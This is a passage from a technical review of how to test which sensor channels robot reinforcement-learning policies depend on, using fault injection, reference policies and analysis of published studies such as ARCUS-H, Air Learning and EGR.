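|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | No fault | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No faults | 7 m zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 m zones | No fault | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 m zones | 7 m zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

In the largest zone, training with faults nearly doubled the number of successes and more than doubled the number of crashes. The policy trained without faults tended to stop when its readings made no sense, while the one trained with them kept driving. Someone who saw only the success rates would choose the policy trained with faults, which could be the wrong choice for a delivery robot in a crowded building.

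The reward favours driving on over waiting. It is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a crash, and −0.02 for every other step. Suppose the robot enters a zone after 10 steps. If it waits for the remaining 40, its total reward over those steps is −0.8. If it drives on for ten steps, the total is about 0.8 if it reaches the goal and about −1.2 if it crashes. Ignoring the discount, driving on is better whenever the chance of reaching the goal is above about 19 per cent. A larger penalty for crashing would raise that threshold. The tester can't change the reward a policy was trained on, but can count crashes separately from harmless stops.

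### How ARCUS-H defines a collapse

Most of these tests cover a handful of policies. *ARCUS-H* (2026) is much larger, covering 979,200 episodes across 51 algorithm-environment pairings. It uses eight algorithms, twelve environments, eight kinds of stress and ten seeds, with 240 episodes for each combination of pairing, stress and seed. Its developer self-published the project, posting the preprint on the open repository Zenodo and the code on GitHub, and announcing the results on a Hugging Face forum.

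Under observation noise, policies trained with the widely used algorithms SAC and TD3 had collapse rates of 92.5 per cent and 61.0 per cent, respectively, according to the *ARCUS-H* announcement.

The first version of the preprint combines five measures, called competence, coherence, continuity, integrity and meaning, into one stability score. A collapse means that this score crosses a threshold, rather than a fall or a failed task. That version sets the threshold for each run from the scores before the stress begins, aiming to misclassify at most 5 per cent of undisturbed episodes as collapses. The actual rate was 2.0 per cent.

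With a threshold of this kind, a consistent policy collapses more often than an erratic one for the same loss in average score. Suppose two policies both average 0.80 before the stress, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.10. If the threshold cuts off the lowest 5 per cent of scores before the stress, it lies at about 0.78 for the first policy and 0.64 for the second. If noise then lowers both averages to 0.75, the first policy collapses in almost every episode and the second in about 13 per cent.

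The gap between SAC and TD3 could therefore reflect a difference in how much their scores varied before noise was added, or a real difference in robustness. Publishing each algorithm's return with and without noise, next to the collapse rates, would help distinguish these explanations.

The announcement attributes the gap to entropy, a measure of how random a policy's actions are. SAC rewards randomness during training by maximising

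E[Σ (rₜ + λHₜ)]

where Hₜ is the entropy of the policy at step t and λ is its weight. The claim is that this makes SAC more sensitive to noisy readings, whereas TD3 gains robustness because it adds small random changes to actions when it calculates its training targets. The announcement calls the mechanism clear but reports no experiment that tests it.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. TD3's random changes smooth its value estimates over similar actions, which doesn't necessarily make the policy respond smoothly to similar readings. Random actions also take a SAC policy through more situations in training, which could equally make it more robust. A direct test would train SAC with several values of λ and TD3 with and without smoothing, then add the same noise to all of them. If entropy is the cause, SAC should lose less performance when λ is smaller.

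A pilot with 47 pairings found nearly the same rates, 90.2 and 61.1 per cent, and the announcement describes the larger study as a replication. If the larger study's 51 pairings include most of the original 47, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Either way, it does not identify the cause.

The announcement's other main claim is that a policy's normal reward explains only 3.7 per cent of the variance in its stability, but the statistics printed beside it imply about 5.7 per cent. The announcement gives R² as 0.057 and the unexplained variance as 94.3 per cent, and the reported correlation of 0.240 gives 0.058 when squared. The 3.7 is probably a leftover or a typing error, and it makes little difference to the argument.

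The 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.111 to 0.354, so reward could explain from about 1 to 13 per cent of the variance. The interval may be too narrow, because the calculation uses 255 observations, five for each of the 51 pairings, and observations from the same pairing are unlikely to be independent. With 51 independent observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.09 instead of the reported 0.0001.

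Reward may still be a useful guide within a single environment, even if the correlation across twelve environments is weak. The environments differ in sensitivity to noise, and those differences can hide a relationship that holds among policies for the same task.

In the Atari results, policies with the same network design collapsed at a rate of 13 per cent in Space Invaders and 42 per cent in Pong under the same observation noise. The announcement attributes this difference to the kind of features the network learns in each game, again without a test. A simpler possibility is that Pong depends on a ball only a few pixels wide, which noise can easily hide. In either case, a tester could not have told from the network design which policy was more fragile.

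## Finding which sensor channel a policy depends on

Adding noise to all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings cost the policy most of its return, but the result doesn't show which readings the policy needed. To find out, a tester degrades one channel at a time and leaves the others intact. This single-channel test has five steps:

1. List every number the policy receives and the device that produces it, and put all the numbers from one device into one group.
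2. Choose a fault and a severity for each group.
3. Run the same matched trials with healthy sensors, then once more for each group with only that group degraded.
4. Calculate each group's loss with its uncertainty, and rank the groups. If chance could explain the difference between two groups, they share a rank.
5. Repeat the test with a different kind of fault, because the ranking can depend on the fault.

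Grouping channels by device keeps the policy from recovering the lost information through related channels. Suppose an encoder measures the angle of a robot's knee, and the software calculates the knee's speed from successive angles. If the tester zeroes only the angle, the policy can still track the knee's movement from its speed, but a dead encoder would remove both. Stored readings can also preserve the lost information. If the policy receives the last five readings at every step, the fault should replace them one by one as new readings arrive, as it would on the robot.

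### Four interventions

Testers use four main methods to measure dependence on a channel. They preserve different parts of the signal, so they can give different rankings.

| Intervention | What it preserves | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scaled to the channel's own spread | The average reading and, at low levels, most of the signal | Adds a new error at every step | Loss from imprecise readings |
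| Zeroing or freezing | At most one plausible value | Removes all later information | Loss from missing readings, plus any effect of the constant |
| Readings from another episode | The channel's usual values, and its usual movement if copied in order | Breaks the link with the true state and the other channels | Loss from plausible but false readings |
| Gradient of the action | Everything, since the readings stay as they are | Nothing | How strongly the action responds to a tiny error |

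How much signal survives the noise is easy to calculate. If the noise has k times the channel's spread, the correlation between the noisy reading and the true one is

1/√(1 + k²)

If the added noise has a standard deviation k times the sensor's own, the correlation between the noisy and true readings is 0.998 at k = 1/16, 0.71 at k = 1 and 0.12 at k = 8. The policy therefore loses almost no information at k = 1/16. Strong noise also produces unusual values. If the readings and the noise are normally distributed, k = 8 puts about 70 per cent of the noisy readings more than three of the sensor's standard deviations from the mean, where a healthy sensor's readings almost never fall. A large drop in performance at that level could come from the missing information or from the unusual values.

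Substituting readings from another episode avoids the strange values, but it matters which moment the readings come from. If every run starts with the arm in the same pose, joint readings from the first second of another run are nearly correct for the first second of this one, while readings from a random moment are usually wrong.

### Noise and removal

*Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing* (Wallin, Wiberg and Servin, 2024) uses scaled noise to examine a policy for a forestry crane. The policy, trained with PPO in simulation, moves a grapple to a pile of two to five logs and lifts one or more of them. It succeeded in 95 per cent of 1,000 attempts. Its inputs are a depth image, a greyscale image and 16 numbers, including the grapple's position relative to the target, its opening angle and the weight of its load. The images come from a 3D reconstruction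 of the pile, so they don't change when the grapple picks up a log.

The researchers measured each channel's spread over 1,000 grasp attempts. They then added noise to one channel at a time, at eight levels from 1/16 to 8 times its spread, and averaged the reward over 100 runs per level. The policy depended most on the relative position, followed by the load weight and the opening angle. Noise on the grapple's swing or rotation angle reduced the reward only slightly. The load weight probably matters because the images can't show whether the grapple is holding anything.

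Wallin and colleagues acknowledge that no noise level is completely fair to every channel. For example, the policy receives the load weight as a multiple of the empty grapple's weight, so a single log adds about 0.45. If the grapple holds two logs for a quarter of each attempt and is empty for the rest, the channel's spread is about 0.39, or almost the weight of one log. At the top noise level, the typical error would be the weight of seven logs. A real load sensor would be unlikely to make such an error, so the lower levels are more useful for deciding which sensor needs a backup.

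The same researchers also retrained the policy with some inputs removed or added. The table shows how many training lessons each version passed within 20 million steps, averaged over five runs.

| Inputs during training | Lessons passed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 91.2 | 39.7 |
| Without the greyscale image | 47.0 | 30.9 |
| Without the depth image | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| With the target angle added | 18.6 | 10.2 |
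| With the crane's joint angles added | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Without both images, with the target angle added | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Retraining makes the depth image look more important than the greyscale image, but noise on the greyscale image did more damage to the finished policy. Both results can be right, because depth may be essential early in training and less so later. Retraining measures how easily a policy learns with a set of inputs. Adding the joint angles lowered the number of lessons as much as removing the depth image did, even though a policy could ignore the added inputs. The training settings had also been tuned for the original inputs. To find out what a finished policy depends on, the tester has to degrade that policy's inputs.

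*Air Learning* (Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues, 2019) tested which inputs simulated drones depended on by removing inputs from their policies without retraining them. The drones had to reach a goal in a 50-by-50-metre arena. Each policy was trained with DQN and received a depth image, the drone's velocity, and a position vector giving the goal's distance and its offset along two axes. Every test used the same 100 random layouts. The success rates are percentages for the arena without obstacles.

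| Inputs | Success |
|---|---|
| All | 91 |
| Without velocity | 53 |
| Without position | 42 |
| Without the depth image | 7 |

The depth image clearly matters most, but the order of the other two channels is less certain. If the tests had used separate layouts, the 95 per cent interval for the 11-point difference would run from about −3 to 25 points. Since they used the same layouts, McNemar's test would be more suitable.

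Krishnan and colleagues explain that, without the position vector, the drone had no information about where the goal was but could keep flying until it happened to reach it. Success therefore doesn't show that the policy could find the goal in some other way, and a drone that wanders at random would be a useful baseline. Wandering works less well among obstacles, where a crash is more likely.

The drone's heavy reliance on the depth image is surprising because the arena had no obstacles except the walls. Krishnan and colleagues point out that the image supplies most of the features that the network combines, but a network can give many features little weight. The policy may also have used the image to work out which way the drone was facing, since the goal's offset is measured along fixed axes and no input gives the drone's heading directly. The replacement value could matter too. For example,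 a depth image full of zeros would look like a wall touching the camera. Repeating the test with a frozen image, and again with an image of open space, would help separate these explanations.

Without the depth image, the drone never reached the goal among static obstacles, and its success rate among moving obstacles fell from 61 per cent to zero. These results show how strongly the policies depend on the image, but judging whether that dependence is a defect requires a comparison with another policy.

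### Missing readings and false readings

A false reading can do more harm than a missing one. *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) tests this on a small policy for the LIBERO tabletop tasks. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so its scores are evidence only about test design. It predicts what its cameras and joint sensors will report, compares the predictions with the actual readings, and uses the errors to correct its internal state. The readings affect its actions only through these errors, so a tester can remove a channel by ignoring its prediction error, without choosing a value for the missing readings.

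To simulate false readings, they replaced between 25 and 100 per cent of one channel's recent observations with observations from an unrelated episode. They ran each condition 20 times on each of ten tasks with each of seven trained copies of the policy, for 1,400 runs per group of tasks. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points. Joint readings include the state of the gripper.

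| Intervention | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera ignored | −3.5 | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Joint readings ignored | −2.8 | −1.4 | −14.2 |
| Both ignored | −6.4 | −9.6 | −12.2 |
| 25% of joint readings false | −5.7 | −4.4 | −49.7 |
| 50% of camera readings false | Less than 5 either way | Less than 5 either way | Less than 5 either way |

On the object tasks, making a quarter of the joint readings false reduced performance more than three times as much as ignoring all of them. A policy that ignores the channel follows its own predictions, whereas one that uses false readings corrects itself towards the wrong state. Sawada and Kasahara found that false joint readings remained more harmful than false camera readings as the share of false readings increased.

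The ranking also changed with the intervention. On the goal tasks, removing the camera input hurt performance more than removing the joint readings, but substituting false readings did more harm for the joints than for the camera. The removal test is more useful for deciding which sensor needs a backup, and the substitution test for deciding which needs a check that rejects implausible readings.

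Ignoring one channel reduced success only slightly, partly because the tasks require little sensing. When it ignored both channels, the policy had no sensor readings to act on but still succeeded in 74 to 79 per cent of runs. Most of the tasks must be similar enough from run to run that a memorised movement works. Testing one channel at a time on such tasks can't reveal much dependence on any sensor, even if the same policy would need that sensor on other tasks.

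In *VISTA*, Leiva-Vélez, Claudio Quiros and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between missing and false information in a policy trained with PPO. The policy decides which of 240 satellites and pieces of debris each of four ground sensors should track. Two of the sensors work better at short range and two at long range, and the policy gets each sensor's type from a learned label. The researchers changed only these labels, keeping the weights, the random seeds and the sensors themselves the same.

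| Labels | Average position uncertainty at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.464 km | – |
| Neutral | 0.526 km | 13.5% |
| Exchanged | 0.816 km | 75.9% |

When the labels are exchanged, the policy treats a short-range sensor as a long-range one and chooses targets accordingly. The neutral label is the average of the two learned labels, and the policy never received that average during training. The 13.5 per cent increase may therefore come from the unfamiliar input as well as the lost information. The experiment tests the labels that describe the sensors rather than the sensors' readings, but the same comparison works for any channel that can be blanked or swapped.

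### When a changed action doesn't change the outcome

A faster method than running every degraded trial to the end is to record a set of nominal runs, alter one channel in the recording, and measure how much the policy's actions change. But a recording doesn't show whether the robot would have recovered from the altered action.

Suppose the GPS car follows the middle of a lane. At every step it moves halfway back towards the middle, according to its reading:

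xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5(xₜ + eₜ)

Here x is the car's true distance from the middle in metres and e is the GPS error. If a single reading is wrong by 1 m, the car moves 0.5 m off course. The next readings are correct, so the distance shrinks to 0.25 m, then 0.125 m, and so on. If every reading is wrong by 0.1 m, the action in the recording changes by only 0.05 m per step, a tenth as much. But the car settles 0.1 m from the middle, because its GPS reading there is zero. If part of the lane has only 0.08 m to spare, the constant error causes a crash, while the single error may not if it happens where there is more room.

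A small change in action at a critical moment, such as when a gripper closes, can cause the robot to lose the object. Recorded actions are therefore useful for choosing which channels to examine first, but not for the final ranking.

Altering a channel in recordings shows when a policy uses that channel, and for which action. Wallin and colleagues altered one channel at a time in recordings of 1,000 grasps. Errors in the greyscale image affected the positioning and rotation of the grapple as well as when it closed, while errors in the depth image mostly affected when it closed. Noise on the greyscale image also changed this policy's actions more than noise on the depth image did, which matches the larger loss in reward in the complete runs.

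The gradient measures the same kind of response for a very small error. It is the g in the noise formula for HalfCheetah. Its size depends on the reading's unit, so to compare channels, a tester should multiply each gradient by the channel's spread. The gradient can also miss the effect of large errors. When the steering is already at its limit, a small error in a reading changes nothing, but a large one may turn the wheel the other way.

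Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, used gradients to study policies that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The policies received 10 physical readings, such as speed and position on the track, along with 19 laser distances and a colour image. The researchers trained them with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and NAF, with and without sensor dropout. Sensor dropout randomly removes sensors during training, choosing among the seven combinations that leave at least one of the three working.

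The gradient test used a simpler form of dropout that removed either the camera or the other two sensors. The test's result is a ratio, the sensitivity of the steering and acceleration commands to the physical and laser features divided by their sensitivity to the image features. A ratio of 1 means the two gradients are equally large.

| Algorithm and environment | Without dropout | With dropout |
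|---|---|---|
| NAF, training environment | 1.651 | 1.284 |
| NAF, test environment | 1.722 | 1.086 |
| DDPG, training environment | 1.458 | 1.168 |
| DDPG, test environment | 1.468 | 1.171 |

Liu and colleagues interpret a ratio close to 1 as nearly equal importance. This holds only if the features have comparable scales, because doubling one group's values and halving its weights would halve its gradient without changing the driving.

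Without dropout, the ratio is above 1, so the policies respond more strongly to small errors in the physical and laser features than in the image. But in the same paper's removal test, their performance fell sharply when they lost the camera. A policy can depend on the image as a whole even if it responds weakly to a small error in it.

The method used to remove sensors may also have increased the loss. The random-failure test multiplied the remaining features to make up for the missing ones, as the dropout training does. The image supplies 87.9 per cent of the features, so removing it multiplies the rest by 1/0.121, or about 8.3. Policies trained without dropout had never received such large values. If the camera test used the same rescaling, the rescaling could have caused part of the loss. Repeating the camera test without it would show whether it did.

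A more direct measure is how much the action varies between sensor combinations. For DDPG, dropout cut the variance of the steering from 0.333 to 0.030, a much larger change than in the gradient ratio. For NAF, dropout alone cut the variance only from 0.118 to 0.082, but adding a training penalty for disagreement between the combinations cut it to 0.014. The policies therefore steer more consistently when sensors disappear, but not necessarily well, because a policy that always steers straight ahead would have a variance of zero.

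Liu and colleagues also report that noise lowered the score of a policy trained with dropout by 9.8 per cent, against 51.7 per cent for a rival system. The rival consists of separate policies for the three sensors and a controller that switches between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

The gradient also has to be taken from the output that produces the policy's actions. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) ranks the magnetic sensors of a fusion device by gradient, and the rankings are almost the same for every dropout rate used in training, with a rank correlation above 0.96. But the gradients come from an additional output that estimates the shape of the plasma, so the ranking shows which sensors matter for that estimate. The control commands may depend on other sensors.

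### Channels that can replace each other

A single-channel test can make two important sensors look unimportant. Suppose a car can find its position from GPS or by counting the turns of its wheels. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for two policies with the same sensors.

| Channels degraded | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| GPS | 88 | 25 |
| Wheel counter | 87 | 30 |
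| Both | 20 | 20 |

Policy A can use either sensor. It loses only 2 points when one is removed and 3 when the other is, but 70 when both are. Someone who saw only the single-channel results might remove both sensors to save money. Policy B was trained with two sensors that always agreed, and it fails when either one is wrong. Liu and colleagues warn about such policies, for which a redundant sensor adds another possible point of failure.

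The extra loss from degrading channels i and j together is

extra loss = Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢ − Lⱼ

where L is the drop from the nominal score. For policy A, it is 70 − 2 − 3 = 65 points, which suggests that each sensor can cover for the other. For policy B, it is 70 − 65 − 60 = −55 points, because the policy had little left to lose after the first failure. With matched trials, the tester can also count the emergent failures.

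The forestry crane's grapple angle and images may be such a pair. Noise on the grapple's rotation angle did little harm, and Wallin and colleagues conclude that the policy rotates the grapple using the images and the rotation speed. But the policy might also use the angle when the images are poor. Comparing its performance when both are degraded with its performance when only the images are degraded would show whether it does.

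Liu and colleagues tested all six ways of blocking one or two of their three sensors. The policies trained with dropout could still drive on the physical readings alone, with both the laser and the camera blocked. With three sensors, such a complete test is cheap, but the number of pairs grows quickly. For n channels there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Test with six channels | Conditions | Runs with 100 matched trials |
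|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensors, run twice | 2 | 200 |
| Single channels | 6 | 600 |
| Pairs | 15 | 1,500 |
| Total | 23 | 2,300 |

For five trained copies of the policy, the total is 11,500 runs. Testing the 20 possible groups of three would add another 10,000.

Most pairs of channels aren't worth testing together. The best candidates are channels that measure the same thing by different means, such as GPS and a wheel counter, especially if performance dropped little when each was degraded alone. Channels that share a cable, power supply or processor also need a joint test, whatever their separate results, because they can fail together. If degrading one channel alone reduces success to a random policy's level, adding a second fault will reveal little.

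A tester can also check many pairs at once by degrading all the channels that looked unimportant together. Suppose degrading any one of four of the six channels lowered the score only slightly. Those four form six pairs, but one test with all four degraded takes 100 runs. If the score barely drops, the policy can tolerate this fault in all four at once, and a hidden loss from any pair is unlikely, though two errors can occasionally cancel out. If the score falls substantially, the tester can run the six pairs separately, then the groups of three if no pair explains the loss.

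## Telling missing information from brittle reliance

A policy can fail without a sensor for two reasons. The other sensors may lack information that the task requires, as when the humanoid with a covered camera could not detect the edge of a gap. Or they may supply enough information, but the policy fails to use it. This is brittle reliance, as in the invented car policy that lost 65 points without GPS although its wheel counter still worked. A single-channel test can measure the same drop in both cases, but missing information requires another sensor, while brittle reliance requires a different policy.

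### Two sensors that read the same distance

Let x be a cart's distance from its target. Without control, the distance grows by 20 per cent at every step. Two sensors measure it, and the controller subtracts a weighted sum of their readings:

x′ = 1.2x − (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂)

When both sensors work, y₁ and y₂ both equal x. If the weights add up to 1, the next distance is 0.2x however the controller divides the weight, so a nominal test can't distinguish one division from another. If sensor 1 fails and reads zero, the next distance becomes (1.2 − w₂)x, which is 0.2x if all the weight is on sensor 2 and 1.2x if it is all on sensor 1.

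| Weights | Factor per step, both sensors working | Factor per step, sensor 1 dead | Distance after 10 steps with sensor 1 dead, from 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 m |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 cm |
| Changed to 0 and 1 by a controller that knows of the fault | 0.2 | 0.2 | Almost zero |

The cart approaches its target whenever w₂ is above 0.2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it drifts away, although sensor 2 reports the exact distance throughout. If both sensors read zero, the factor is 1.2 for any weights, and no controller can do better because it has no information about where the cart is.

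A controller with memory could discover the fault by itself. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the target and the weights are equal. The sensors read 0 and 1, so the controller moves the cart by −0.5 m. If sensor 1 were right, the cart would now be at −0.5 m, but sensor 1 still reads 0. If sensor 2 were right, the cart would be at 0.5 m, which is what sensor 2 reads. One step of memory and a model of the cart's motion are enough to identify the dead sensor.

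### Comparing with a reference policy

A neural network has no pair of weights that a tester can read off in this way. The tester can instead run a reference policy, a second policy that shows what is achievable under the fault. Let N and D be the tested policy's nominal and degraded scores, and R the reference policy's score with the same fault on the same matched trials. The loss then splits into two parts:

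N − D = (N − R) + (R − D)

R − D is loss that the reference policy avoided, so it is evidence of brittle reliance. N − R is loss that the reference policy did not avoid, either because the information is missing or because the reference policy is not very good. The avoidable loss is therefore at least R − D.

In the invented GPS example, policy A can serve as the reference for policy B. Both scored 90 per cent with all sensors, but without GPS policy A scored 88 per cent and policy B scored 25 per cent. Policy B lost 65 points, and 63 of them were avoidable because policy A lost only 2. If the best reference policy had scored only 28 per cent without GPS, just 3 of the 65 points would have counted as avoidable, and the tester would have had little evidence against policy B.

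| Reference policy | What its success shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the channel | The remaining channels suffice | It may fail because it trained badly |
| Told of the fault | The remaining channels suffice once the policy knows which one is dead | The tested policy may have no way to find out |
| Trained with the fault | Preparation helps | It may do worse with healthy sensors |
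| Built differently, such as a short program or a human player | The task is possible under the fault | It differs in many ways, so it does not show why the tested policy failed |

If a reference policy succeeds under the fault, the remaining inputs are sufficient for the task, and the original policy's failure reflects brittle reliance. If the reference policy fails, the cause could be either missing information or inadequate training. For example, the forestry-crane policies trained without a depth image passed about a ninth as many lessons as those with the original inputs. Using one of them as the reference would make the depth image look indispensable even if better training could produce a policy that works without it. The tester should also report the reference policy's nominal score, since a policy that copes with the fault may perform worse when the sensors work normally.

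### A reading that walking robots could do without

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) disturbed one sensor reading in five simulated walking and swimming tasks, either by adding noise of various strengths or by fixing the reading at 0 or 5. The performance of policies trained with SAC fell rapidly. Policies trained with PPO and with ARS, a simple random search over linear policies, lost less performance.

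One of their reference policies is built differently. It moves each joint in a fixed rhythm, where the desired angle at any moment is

a · sin(θ + φ) + b

An optimiser chooses the constants, and the phase θ advances with time. The rhythm receives no observations, so a faulty reading can't affect it. The table gives average returns without faults.

| Task | SAC | Fixed rhythm | Rhythm as a share of SAC |
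|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 27% |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 23% |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 31% |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | 148% |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,508 | 47% |

In HalfCheetah, the rhythm shows that a robot can earn a return of 2,400 without the reading, but not whether a fall from 10,538 to 2,400 would be avoidable. Raffin and colleagues had a stronger reference for that question, a SAC policy trained with noise on the same reading. Training with noise reduced the drop in return. They conclude that this policy had learned to disregard the reading, while the ordinary SAC policy was highly sensitive to a reading it did not need. Training SAC without the reading would test this conclusion more directly, because a policy trained with moderate noise may still use the signal somewhat.

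The rhythm's immunity also depends on where the fault enters. A separate low-level controller uses the true joint angles to turn the desired angles into motor torques. On a real robot, a broken joint sensor could disturb this controller too.

### A racing car with blocked sensors

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) compared a neural network with a short, readable program in the racing simulator TORCS. They trained the network with DDPG on 29 sensor readings, then searched for a program that imitated it. In the fault test, they randomly blocked the readings of engine speed and of the car's position across the track. The table gives the distance driven before a crash, in metres.

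| Policy | CG-Speedway-1, 50% blocked | CG-Speedway-1, 90% blocked | Aalborg, 50% blocked | Aalborg, 90% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 21 | 17 | 71 | 20 |
| Program | 1,976 | 200 | 1,477 | 287 |

Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the program depends on them. Its throttle rule uses no others. The network had 27 more readings and still crashed after 21 m. The program covered 1,976 m, which shows that such an early crash was not inevitable.

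The program is a poor reference for the 90 per cent test. Its distance fell to 200 m, but it ignores 27 readings, so its result can't show whether those readings would have been enough. A network trained without the two blocked sensors would be more informative.

It is also unclear why the program did better. It stores the last five readings, but its throttle rule does not use them to fill gaps. One term of the rule subtracts the latest engine-speed reading from the previous one and multiplies the difference by 48.79. If a blocked reading arrives as zero after a reading of 0.44, this term adds 48.79 × 0.44 = 21.5 to the throttle command, then subtracts the same amount when the reading returns to 0.44. The simulator limits the command, so the throttle would jump between its upper and lower limits. Replacing blocked readings with zero may do less harm to the steering, because a position reading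 of zero places the car exactly in the middle of the track, which is a fairly harmless error for a program that steers gently.

Driving style is another possible cause. The network lapped the easier track in 54 seconds and the program in 62, and the network's steering commands varied more than four times as much. In the same experiments, the networks had also crashed on unfamiliar tracks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) reexamined that result by halving the reward for forward speed and training 30 new networks on the easier track. Of the 13 that learned to complete it, 10 also completed one unfamiliar track and 9 completed another.

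This weakens the claim that programs generalise better because they are programs. It doesn't explain the blocked-sensor result, since a car starting from rest can't build up much speed in 21 m. But one of the cautious networks would be a better reference policy than the program, because it differs from the original network in fewer ways.

### Useless cameras and sufficient ones

A sensor may matter at one moment and not the next. Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, describe a two-armed robot whose wrist cameras show only the floor while it drives across a room. Objects placed in view of these cameras can still make it stop. When the same kind of robot reaches into a shelf and a board blocks its head camera, it may stop even though a wrist camera shows the target. These policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

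Yang and colleagues define two failures for a given sensor and moment:

- *Nuisance sensitivity*: disturbing the sensor does not change the success rate, because the sensor is irrelevant at that moment, but it does change the policy's actions.
- *Single-modality insufficiency*: the sensor is sufficient on its own, so running the policy with only that sensor preserves the success rate, but the policy acts differently than it does with all sensors.

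These definitions, taken literally, exclude the examples that motivate them. If a robot stops because of its wrist cameras, its success rate falls, so those cameras would not count as irrelevant. The definitions work better if "irrelevant" and "sufficient" describe what a good reference policy could do, regardless of what happens to the policy being tested.

The researchers give each camera an evidence score, E, based on how much of its image the task's objects fill compared with the camera that shows them best. They classify a camera as useless during a skill if E is below 0.01 in at least 75 per cent of the frames, and as useful otherwise. A "useful" camera may therefore show the target in little more than a quarter of the frames, so a robot left with only that camera could lack information it needs.

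They test four conditions:

| Condition | Corrupted sensors | Failure tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | – |
| NoUseless | The useless one | Nuisance sensitivity |
| UsefulOnly | All except one useful sensor | Single-modality insufficiency |
| SingleUseful | All except the only useful sensor | Both at once |

Their training method, Evidence-Gated Regularization (EGR), penalises both failures. It adds two terms to the usual imitation loss:

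loss = imitation loss + 0.2 · L₁ + 0.1 · L₂

L₁ grows when corrupting a low-evidence camera changes the policy's output, and L₂ grows when corrupting everything except a high-evidence camera changes it. The L₁ penalty applies when the evidence score E is below 0.2 and the L₂ penalty when E is above 0.5. Both penalties increase as E moves further from the threshold. The evidence scores are needed only during training.

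The simulated benchmark has 11 navigation skills and 36 manipulation skills, and it corrupts images by covering 30 to 70 per cent of the image with black rectangles. One test suite uses recorded frames and measures how much the corruption increases the error between the policy's actions and the demonstrated ones. The other runs each skill 20 times and counts successes. The table compares the standard policy, π0.5, with EGR and with ModDrop, a version trained with sensor dropout. All figures are percentages.

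| Test | π0.5 | ModDrop | EGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation success, Clean | 42.3 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Navigation success, SingleUseful | 15.5 | 15.5 | 37.3 |
| Manipulation success, Clean | 12.5 | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| Manipulation success, NoUseless | 9.4 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| Manipulation success, UsefulOnly | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Increase in action error, navigation, SingleUseful | 31.4 | 37.4 | 15.8 |
| Increase in action error, manipulation, NoUseless | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
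| Increase in action error, manipulation, UsefulOnly | 158.5 | 137.7 | 121.8 |

With EGR as the reference policy, the standard policy's 26.8-point loss in navigation splits into 5.0 points from missing information and 21.8 from brittle reliance, so most of the loss was avoidable, at least for these skills. The evidence for other skills is weaker because the two policies differed on only 4 of the 11 skills. All four differences favoured EGR, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with four differences.

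In manipulation with one useful camera, the loss of 9.7 points splits into 6.4 and 3.3. The 6.4 points could reflect missing information or the limits of EGR. The standard policy also rarely succeeded to begin with. Its success rate averaged 2.78 per cent over 36 skills, with a standard error of the same size, which can happen only if all the successes come from a single skill. Since 2.78 per cent is one in 36, the policy must have succeeded in all 20 runs of that skill and in none of the runs of the other 35.

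The recorded frames helped detect a reaction to the corrupted cameras, but not predict which policy would succeed. In navigation with corrupted images, EGR had a higher mean squared error than the standard policy (0.090 versus 0.081), but it succeeded more than twice as often when the robot had to complete the task. EGR's error rose by a smaller percentage partly because it was already larger with clean images.

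The hardware trials give clearer evidence of brittle reliance. One robot had two arms and three cameras, and the other had one arm, a camera and two touch sensors. In the "unfamiliar object" condition, the researchers placed an object in a camera's view that the policy had not encountered in training. The table shows the number of successes.

| Robot and condition | Trials per policy | Standard policy | EGR |
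|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, Clean | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Two arms, NoUseless | 40 | 21 | 36 |
| Two arms, UsefulOnly | 40 | 10 | 29 |
| Two arms, unfamiliar object | 40 | 12 | 34 |
| Touch sensors, Clean | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Touch sensors, SingleUseful | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Touch sensors, unfamiliar object | 20 | 11 | 14 |

On the two-armed robot, EGR succeeded slightly more often with one useful camera than the standard policy did with all three intact. That camera therefore supplied enough information for normal performance, and the standard policy's 18 lost successes were avoidable. Its 10 lost successes on the robot with touch sensors were also avoidable. The difference between 14 and 11 successes with an unfamiliar object on that robot could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

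### Why training produces brittle reliance

If two sensors always agree in training, the reward doesn't determine how a policy should divide its reliance between them. In the cart example, the result depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each step of simple gradient training changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If training continues until the weights add up to 1, weights that start at 0.2 and 0.2 end at 0.5 and 0.5, while weights that start at 0.6 and −0.2 end at 0.9 and 0.1.

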